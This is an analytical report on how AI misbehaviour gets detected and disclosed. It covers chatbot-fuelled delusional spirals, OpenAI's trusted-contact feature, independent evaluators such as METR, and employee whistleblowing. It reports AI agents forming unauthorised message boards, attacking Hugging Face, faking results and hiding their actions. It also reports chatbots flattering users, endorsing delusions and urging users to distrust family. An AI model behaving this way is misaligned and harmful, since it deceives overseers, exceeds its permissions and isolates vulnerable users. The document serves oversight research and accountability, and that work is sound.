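How an incident is classified can affect whether a company discloses it. In May, during a security test, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). The press reported it in September. Google said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test and stopped each time, so the episode was not an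 example of misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend.

The model entered three companies' websites without their permission, which would count as misbehaviour under a definition that ignores intent, even if Google is right about why the model did it. If developers disclose only what they regard as misalignment, the published record will leave out cases in which an outsider had good reason to complain.

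Most of these accounts also come from organisations with a reputation to protect. AISI was frank about its mistakes but chose which to emphasise. By early September, OpenAI had published details only of the Hugging Face attack, though it acknowledged that its agents had targeted other sites. Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps, but METR (2026), which examined the Hugging Face attack, did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI or how OpenAI investigated itself.

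Honest accounts can disagree about who deserves the credit. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code in its opening summary, and mentions a suspicious member of the public only further down. Reuters reported that Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer came to agree with him. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so we don't know whether the change would have gone through without Demir, which we would need to know to judge how much an unconnected ally added.

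False alarms are mostly missing from the record as well. Presumably, maintainers reject some harmless changes because a stranger has called them malicious, and moderators delete some innocent messages that look automated, but these mistakes seldom become news. Incident reports therefore can't show how often a warning like Demir's is right. They also leave out people who noticed something odd, heard two confident replies and said no more.

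*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting near-misses as well as accidents. A similar system for AI agents could collect reports from maintainers who refuse a suspicious change and never find out who sent it. If it also recorded suspicions that proved unfounded, researchers could begin to estimate how often outsiders are right. It would still miss cases nobody noticed, so researchers would need to compare its reports with searches of the developers' own logs.

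## Chat logs and personal accounts: friends and family of chatbot users

The student who suspected an AI agent on GitHub could read and run its code, but the friends and relatives of someone who confides in a chatbot rarely have comparable evidence, because the conversation is on the user's phone. Chat logs that users have given to researchers provide some of this missing evidence, as do accounts by users and the people close to them. Most of this material is about cases in which a chatbot seems to have reinforced a delusion.

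### Delusional spirals and "AI psychosis"

In a delusional spiral, long conversations with a chatbot leave the user very confident of an outlandish belief, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* explains that this builds up when the user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it, helps to develop it, and gives endless attention and reassurance. The chatbot doesn't push back, as a friend or therapist normally would at some point.

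The "ideal Bayesians" in the first title are imaginary users who weigh evidence exactly as probability theory requires. In the paper's mathematical model, even they can spiral. Restricting the chatbot to true statements makes this less likely but does not prevent it, presumably because the chatbot can still mention some truths and leave out others. So a sister who checks every claim her brother's chatbot makes and finds no error may still have reason to worry.

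The press usually calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that can also occur in psychosis, and that "AI-associated delusions" has been suggested as an alternative term. "AI psychosis" also seems to imply that the AI is the cause. Tan's essay about his own breakdown, *Surviving AI Psychosis*, cites a psychiatrist who regards heavy chatbot use as a trigger that usually acts together with other factors. A confidant doesn't have to determine the cause before getting help, but one who blames only the chatbot might overlook drugs, lack of sleep or an earlier illness.

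Nobody knows how common spirals are. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. As *An Echo Chamber of One* points out, this figure doesn't distinguish psychosis from AI-associated delusions. It also includes people who were already ill and whom ChatGPT may not have affected, and it could leave out users whose delusions the company's methods didn't detect.

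### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Users or their relatives supplied the logs, some through an online survey and others through the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their results describe delusional spirals but not how many users enter them.

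The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might do and had a Gemini model decide which codes applied to each message. The table gives the average share across users.

| What the message did | Share of the chatbot's or user's messages | Users with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 19 |
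| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29% | 19 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 18 |
| Chatbot claimed a unique connection with the user | 8% | 17 |
| Chatbot said that other people admired the user, or would | 4% | 15 |
| Chatbot explained away contrary evidence | 3% | 16 |
| User expressed a delusion | 15.5% | 18 |
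| User felt alone or misunderstood | 2% | 16 |

These percentages are probably too high. Human raters checked 560 of the labels. In the half that came from randomly chosen messages, Gemini applied a code 49 times, while a majority of the raters applied it only 25 times. Gemini was fairly reliable in labeling claims of sentience but much less so for grand significance, where the raters agreed with only 4 of the 13 labels they checked.

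The logs are also from older models. Where the model is known, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 users who had been through spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in these ways.

The messages about other people matter most to a confidant. In messages that claimed a unique connection, the chatbot compared itself favourably with others, for example by promising to keep telling the user the truth "even if no one else listens". The human raters confirmed 7 of the 11 labels they checked for this code, so the true share of such messages may be nearer 5% than 8%. The chatbots sometimes praised other people too, but often by telling users how much those people would admire them, which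 is little help to a friend who has doubts.

One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. Someone who believes this could easily see a friend's next objection as part of the suppression.

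None of the 28 codes covers advice to avoid or distrust a particular person, so the study doesn't measure how often chatbots give it. But there are individual reports of such advice. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a mother's account of a chatbot that described her son's parents as dangerous and told him to stop his prescribed medication. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who cut ties with his family after a chatbot advised him to.

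Chatbots may also draw people away from their friends by taking up their time. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and users already attached to the chatbot may both write such messages and talk for longer.

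### What relatives report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 about themselves. The other 90 came from people who knew a user, mostly close relatives and partners, with only eight from friends.

Social isolation appeared in 84% of the reports by other people and 31% of users' own reports. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that they might be ill, appeared in 60% and 22% respectively. Someone who has lost insight is unlikely to report it, so relatives may well notice things that users can't. But the two groups described different people, and relatives may write mainly about the most serious cases. The relatives' form also asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others.

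Users sometimes gave information that relatives and friends left out, so a clinician would want to hear from both. More than half of the users mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the relatives and friends, whose form had no question about it.

Only eight reports (4%) described a recovery, all of them written by users, while thirty described continuing symptoms. Most of the others didn't make the outcome clear, and families have less reason to fill in a form about harm once their relative is well again, so the reports can't be used to estimate how many people recover. Everyone who sent a report already believed that a chatbot was involved. Morrin and colleagues warn that the reports are unverified and show neither how common such harm is nor whether chatbots caused it.

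### What friends and relatives did

**Anthony Tan**, a technology founder, had written his master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions. In late 2024 he was working with ChatGPT on a moral theory that he hoped would make advanced AI safe, and he gradually came to feel essential to humanity's survival. He told friends about the project and they were supportive, but he never went into much detail because he wanted to perfect the ideas first.

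His friends had no reason for alarm, since plenty of graduates have a big theory. They didn't know how deeply he was involved with ChatGPT or what it was telling him about his importance. Their support was sincere, but it wasn't evidence that the theory made sense.

They found out when he sent several of them strange, paranoid messages that December. People called him, and his roommate and a friend persuaded him to go to hospital. They only had to see that he was unwell and get him to people who could treat him, not refute his theory. He left about three weeks later, after he had been given medication and was sleeping again.

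Tan is sure that his friends saved him from a more serious breakdown. This is plausible, since untreated psychosis can get worse, but nobody can know what would have happened without them. He also says he had exams coming up, had gone days without sleep, had taken cannabis and had been through a milder episode before. His friends clearly helped him reach treatment, but it is less clear that they brought about his recovery.

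**"Michael".** 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man it calls David, whose friend Michael posted a request for help with some code. David found that the code either failed to run or did nothing. Michael then sent him thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations, in which broken code alternated with spirituality and quantum physics. Michael believed he had found a critical flaw in physics.

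David could test the code himself and compare Michael with the man he had known for years. They had often discussed religion and theories about the world, so an unusual idea alone would not have worried him, but he was struck that Michael now spoke as if it were all obvious, like a member of a cult. If David had asked ChatGPT whether the theory was sound, he would have been relying on the system he was trying to check.

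**Allan Brooks and Chad Nicholls.** Brooks, who lives in Toronto, spent three weeks in 2025 in a spiral, with ChatGPT insisting that he had broken cryptographic codes with newly invented mathematics and become a national security risk. After he recovered, he spoke publicly about the episode and became a moderator of a support group, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*.

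Nicholls, a software engineer, saw Brooks on CNN. For six months Nicholls had believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy, and his relationships with his family had suffered. ChatGPT had told him he was uniquely qualified to make such discoveries. That claim is harder to believe after learning that ChatGPT told another man something very similar. Nicholls contacted Brooks, who added him to the group.

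A wife who says "it's only flattering you" is giving an opinion. Brooks was a stranger, but he could give Nicholls something his family probably couldn't, a story to compare with his own conversations. Not everyone responds as Nicholls did. Brooks says he gets just as many emails from people still in a spiral, who tell him that he was never deluded and had been onto something.

Other confidants had less success. One retired woman flew to stay with her son, who was addicted to drugs and increasingly absorbed in ChatGPT. On the worst nights he didn't want her near him but wanted to know she was there, so she sat at the top of the stairs and talked to him. She also messaged crisis lines and "Dex", a moderator of the support group. Harrison Dupré doesn't report whether her son recovered.

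Dex joined after his wife began to write in what seemed like a foreign language and he discovered that she believed she was talking to spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. They are divorcing, and he is still looking for a way to get through to her.

Tan had an acute crisis that a hospital could treat, while Dex's wife seems to have a lasting belief and may not think she needs treatment. So these cases don't show that Tan's friends did the right thing and Dex the wrong thing.

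### Advice to confidants

Clinicians usually advise people close to someone with a delusion to stay in contact, listen, and ask about the belief instead of attacking it directly. Experts who spoke to 404 Media say the first step is to recognise that someone needs help, and that approaching them with careful compassion is the hardest part. Tan, who is not a clinician, recommends non-stigmatising language. He lists warning signs such as grandiose thinking, disturbed sleep, sudden mood changes, social withdrawal, and strange new projects or beliefs.

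This advice makes sense because psychiatry defines a delusion as a belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence, so a better argument is unlikely to be enough. An argument can also end the relationship, and the user will still have the chatbot, which will keep replying and praising them. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, adds that people hate to admit that something has manipulated them.

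The advice on how to talk to someone in a spiral has stronger reasoning than evidence behind it. The evidence comes mostly from clinical experience with delusions unrelated to chatbots, and from a few people's recollections. No trial seems to have compared different approaches. A firm objection might, for instance, work well in the first week and badly in the third month.

A friend can avoid a fight without agreeing. A friend who agrees just to keep the peace gives the user a human supporter in addition to the chatbot, and Asch's experiments suggest that even one supporter can make a belief easier to hold. It seems better to say, "I don't see it that way, but tell me how you'd know if it was wrong." David asked a similar question when he and Michael discussed how one could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying.

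Questions like this work best when evidence can answer them. The support group's moderators find that mathematical and scientific delusions can sometimes be disproved, while spiritual delusions and conspiracy theories are much harder to dispel. In those cases, a confidant may make more progress by talking about sleep, work or the children, where both people can see that something has changed.

Asking about suicide has better support. Moore and colleagues cite research which found that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, though it needs sensitivity. A confidant who fears that someone is in immediate danger should call the emergency services and discuss the belief later.

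### The Human Line Project's support group

Brisson founded the Human Line Project in 2025, after a court ordered a loved one into hospital following a spiral with ChatGPT. Its support group began with four people and had nearly 200 by late 2025. Members include former "spiralers" (the group's term), friends and relatives, and a few clinicians and researchers. They message each other on Discord and hold several calls a week. The group doesn't claim to offer therapy.

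At first almost anyone could join the group. Some people arrived in the middle of a crisis, posted long AI-written texts about their discoveries and argued that the discoveries were real. Moderators now meet applicants by video before letting them in. New members write an introduction and read other members' introductions, and many are struck by how alike the stories are. Relatives also have their own channel, because someone whose marriage has just ended over a delusion can find it painful to hear another person describe one in loving detail.

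The moderators say they have helped several people out of spirals. They also describe relapses, in which someone leaves the group, goes back to the chatbot and returns after three days or a week or more. Harrison Dupré does not say how many people the group has tried to help or how many are well a year later.

Brisson and Brooks say they have had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt. Some of those people might have recovered anyway, so the results are hard to interpret. The group may still have sped up recovery or prevented relapses, for instance by giving lonely members someone to talk to other than the chatbot. To find out, researchers could follow everyone who applies, including those the moderators turn away, and compare people who join at once with people who join a month later.

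The group could also raise false alarms. Because its members have all seen chatbots do serious harm, they might see a spiral in someone who is merely enthusiastic about an odd hobby. Brooks is suing OpenAI, and the project campaigns on the issue, so neither is a neutral source on how dangerous chatbots are, though that is no reason to doubt the members' accounts of their own lives.

### Naming a trusted contact in ChatGPT

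A confidant can help only after learning that something is wrong, and chatbots don't reliably refer people to others for help. In the 19 logs, when users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them elsewhere only 56% of the time. One of the users died by suicide.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a feature that can alert a confidant directly. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small, trained team then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the team agrees there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short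 message.

The message says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to guidance on how to talk about it. It contains no details or transcript of the conversation.

OpenAI mentions only self-harm as a trigger. A user who thinks he has overturned physics, or who is about to leave his family on a chatbot's advice, would apparently not set off a notice unless he also talked about harming himself. The feature might therefore not have helped Michael, or Tan in the months before his breakdown. Extending it to delusions would be difficult, because reviewers would have to distinguish a delusion from a novel, a role-play or an unusual religion, and a mistaken notice that somebody "may be delusional" could do real damage.

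Some users will not want OpenAI staff to review their most private conversations, or a friend to learn that they mentioned self-harm. The main reply is that the feature is optional and discloses very little. But a message that discloses very little also gives the contact little to judge by, so the contact has to rely on the company's decision that there is something to worry about and find out the rest by asking.

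**False alarms.** OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always reflect what someone is experiencing. Serious cases are rare, so even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of other users would flag about 11,500 people per million, and 87% of those would be false alarms.

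The 1% is invented, but it shows why human review matters. Reviewers can remove most false alarms, at the risk of dismissing some real ones, and the announcement gives no figures for either mistake. A false alarm that gets through leads to an awkward phone call, which seems acceptable when the alternative may be a death. It would be worse if users then stopped mentioning self-harm to anyone, including the chatbot.

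**Abusive relatives.** A controlling husband could insist that his wife name him as her contact, then use a notice he receives to frighten her or to argue that she is an unfit mother. Users choose their contact and can remove them at any time, but this protects only users who feel free to do so. Naming someone outside the household would be safer. Requiring the contact's consent before removal would make matters worse for abused users.

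Easy removal is also risky. If a chatbot convinces a user that her sister is against her, the user can remove her sister just when she needs her. OpenAI had to choose between these risks, and leaving the decision with the user seems right, since the company can't tell from a conversation which relatives are dangerous.

By September 2026, the main problem with ChatGPT's trusted contact feature was that people didn't know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer set up a new account, and ChatGPT never mentioned the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the feature is available to adults in most countries, but only on personal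 accounts.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that offering the feature to all users before any emergency would be ideal. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for something similar, so that they could choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that a chatbot's prompt will persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because such people often believe they are a burden to others.

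OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It would be useful to know how many users have named a contact, how many notices OpenAI has sent, and how often the contact found that the person was in danger. OpenAI could learn the last of these by asking contacts a few days after each notice.

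## Audit trials, laws and investigations: outside evaluators and employees

An outside evaluator is more likely than a friend or relative to gain from saying that a chatbot is harmless, because the company that built it often chooses the evaluator and sometimes pays for the work. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict of interest until economists changed the arrangement for some of them and measured the effect on their honesty.

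### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Under rules against cheating, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and it could lose its licence for a false report.

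These rules did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 factories of this kind in two regions. They left about half under the old system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one for two years. It had four parts:

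- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at factories under the old system, which allowed a comparison. The first two rows of the table are for particulates, an air pollutant. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

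| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, but re-checks found that 59% were. The new system removed most but not all of the false reports.

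Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. How truthful auditors were depended heavily on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their work, so an evaluator's good reputation under one arrangement may be a poor guide to their behavior under another.

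Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and the effect fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. The dirtiest factories had the most reason to clean up because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Truthful reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

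The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply under the new system when the accuracy bonuses began, which fits Tirole's argument for rewarding honest supervisors, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because they would want the factory to hire them again. A fixed fee alone would not stop secret payments.

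Re-checking a fifth of the work strongly deters routine lying. If the colleges choose each factory independently, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten factories has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that they will visit at least one of them. Someone who hides a single important finding has only a 20% chance of a re-check. Occasional re-checks would probably deter AI evaluators less than routine liars, because an evaluator who examines one or two companies a year has few findings to re-check.

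### How far the trial applies to AI

AI evaluation has much the same conflict of interest. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can offer less access or choose another evaluator next time, as a factory could choose another auditor. It therefore makes sense for someone other than the company to choose and pay the evaluator. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes something similar to Gujarat's common pool, in which no evaluator would depend on a single funder and AI companies would hold no seats on its board.

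Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI because only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. A company could stay on good terms with all of them, so choosing one at random would do less to protect the evaluator's independence. In the first year of the audit trial, by contrast, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it had room for.

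AI audits are also harder to re-check because they have no equivalent of a pollution reading. An auditor and a college could sample the same chimney and compare the numbers, but two honest teams might disagree about whether an AI system had been deceptive. The system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Factories knew the date of the auditor's visit and could similarly run their filters that day, but the colleges arrived without warning.

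The Gujarat regulator supported the reform from the beginning. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, it approved the changes under study and had members on the study team. AI evaluators usually lack such backing and need the company's permission to see anything that isn't public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' involvement, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. Evaluators who test from outside avoid the company's control but see little of how the company trained the model or uses it internally.

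Finally, the trial mainly tested the auditors' honesty, since they already knew how to measure smoke and waste water. Better incentives won't help an AI evaluator who lacks the skill to find a fault or the data that would reveal it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what a capable evaluator can learn from temporary, negotiated access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

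METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Paying for that use would have been expensive because some of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

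On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss anything nobody thought to look for. METR pointed out this gap, and OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some repeats, from agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

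Other evaluators could copy this step. An evaluator who can't choose the evidence can still compare it with a second record, as the site manager at the building firm compared his delivery notes with the bank statement. But here OpenAI supplied both records. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the data, because about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. These apparently came from small tests of a technique for hiding what an agent had done.

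**Dependence on an AI.** The investigators could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These assistants made errors that took time to find, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an attempt to plant harmful code without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.

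METR saw no specific case of its AI assistants lying, but could not rule it out. Its staff were honest and skilled, but they got some of their information from the model they were investigating. METR deserves credit for acknowledging this. Using another company's model might have reduced the problem, but probably would not have removed it, because models from different companies share many errors.

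**Control over publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but its statement is much better than no information about what was removed.

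METR also admits that, while drafting, its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to be lenient, since they wanted to be hired again. This suggests that refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest.

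One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the forum version of METR's report, was much less impressed with OpenAI than METR was. The commenter called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. If companies would not grant this access voluntarily, the commenter wanted the law to require it after serious incidents.

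METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, it had less access and could not run the main model behind the attack. The company had made that model inaccessible even to its own researchers. Without such access, METR could describe what the agents did but only partly explain why. Its findings still had some value despite the narrow terms, and OpenAI gave it more data each time it returned.

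Wider access also brings risks, because an evaluator who holds a company's secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably require good security without also controlling what the evaluator may conclude.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

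On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that "we will do the same", as quoted in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development*.

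The main argument for such access is that a test shortly before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its AI, which an evaluator can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work itself, but the Hugging Face example supports the argument.

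Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

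Their objection seems right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One fee may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but a joint business with Anthropic gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is closer to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR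 may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

| | Gujarat, new system | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Researchers, at random | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | Anthropic, by agreement with METR |
| Who paid | A common pool | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | Presumably METR, which normally takes no payment for such work |
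| What the evaluator could see | Emissions, on a few days a year | Data that OpenAI supplied | Internal tools and systems, much like a risk assessor on the staff |
| Who received the findings | The regulator and the factory | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The public, after limited redactions |
| Who re-checked the work | Engineering colleges | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known |

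METR has better access at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI, but Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, has less freedom than METR. UA.News reports that it does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replies that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team could still do useful work if it chose for itself what to examine and said plainly what it left out.

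So far there is little evidence for judging the results. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk was low. But METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without this access, so the new reviews don't show what the access added.

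In 2025, outsiders who tested OpenAI's models before release signed confidentiality agreements and needed the company's approval to publish, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, for what it calls a first phase of embedded assessments.

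*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord that several AI companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The first phase may lead to fuller access later, but by Mowshowitz's account the pledge was still unfulfilled at the end of November.

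Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. In October, before these agreements, METR reported that two outsiders had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" that run without the company's permission. The companies let METR publish this, but outsiders can't know what a less cooperative company would have hidden.

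### What employees know and why they may keep quiet

An employee can notice misbehaviour long before an outsider has any reason to look. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. It is unclear when the researchers learned this. In June, the moderator of the German wiki saw what was probably one of these boards but had no way to tell where it came from. Someone who had seen similar boards at OpenAI might have recognised it.

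Employees also know what data exist. Evaluators can ask for the records of a training run only if they know the run took place. METR's investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had compiled the transcripts it gave them. Anthropic now encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. This could be one of the most useful parts of the arrangement, because an employee with a doubt can mention it in conversation without making a formal complaint.

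However, employees who speak up may lose their jobs, friends at work, and shares that make up most of their savings. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened in writing that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

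Employees who own shares also have a reason to believe the company's reassurances, even if nobody threatens them, because their savings depend on its value. Gujarat's reform removed this kind of incentive for auditors by paying them from a common pool, but a company cannot realistically stop paying its own staff. An outsider may therefore be better placed to judge how serious a problem is, even though employees are best placed to notice it.

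Employees may also fear being wrong, because most see only part of a system, and a strange log entry may have an innocent explanation that another team knows. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

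There is little survey evidence on how many employees have kept a concern to themselves. A public statement in July 2026 about the pace of AI development gives a rough indication. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed it, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, did so anonymously, even though several senior executives gave their names. But people choose whether to sign a petition, so it can't show what other employees think, and some may have signed anonymously simply because they dislike publicity.

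A survey would need a high response rate to do better. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 employees and 100 reply, of whom 30 say they have hidden a concern. The true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, depending on how many of the other 900 have also hidden one. Those most afraid of their employer may be the least likely to reply, even if they are promised anonymity.

### What the law protects

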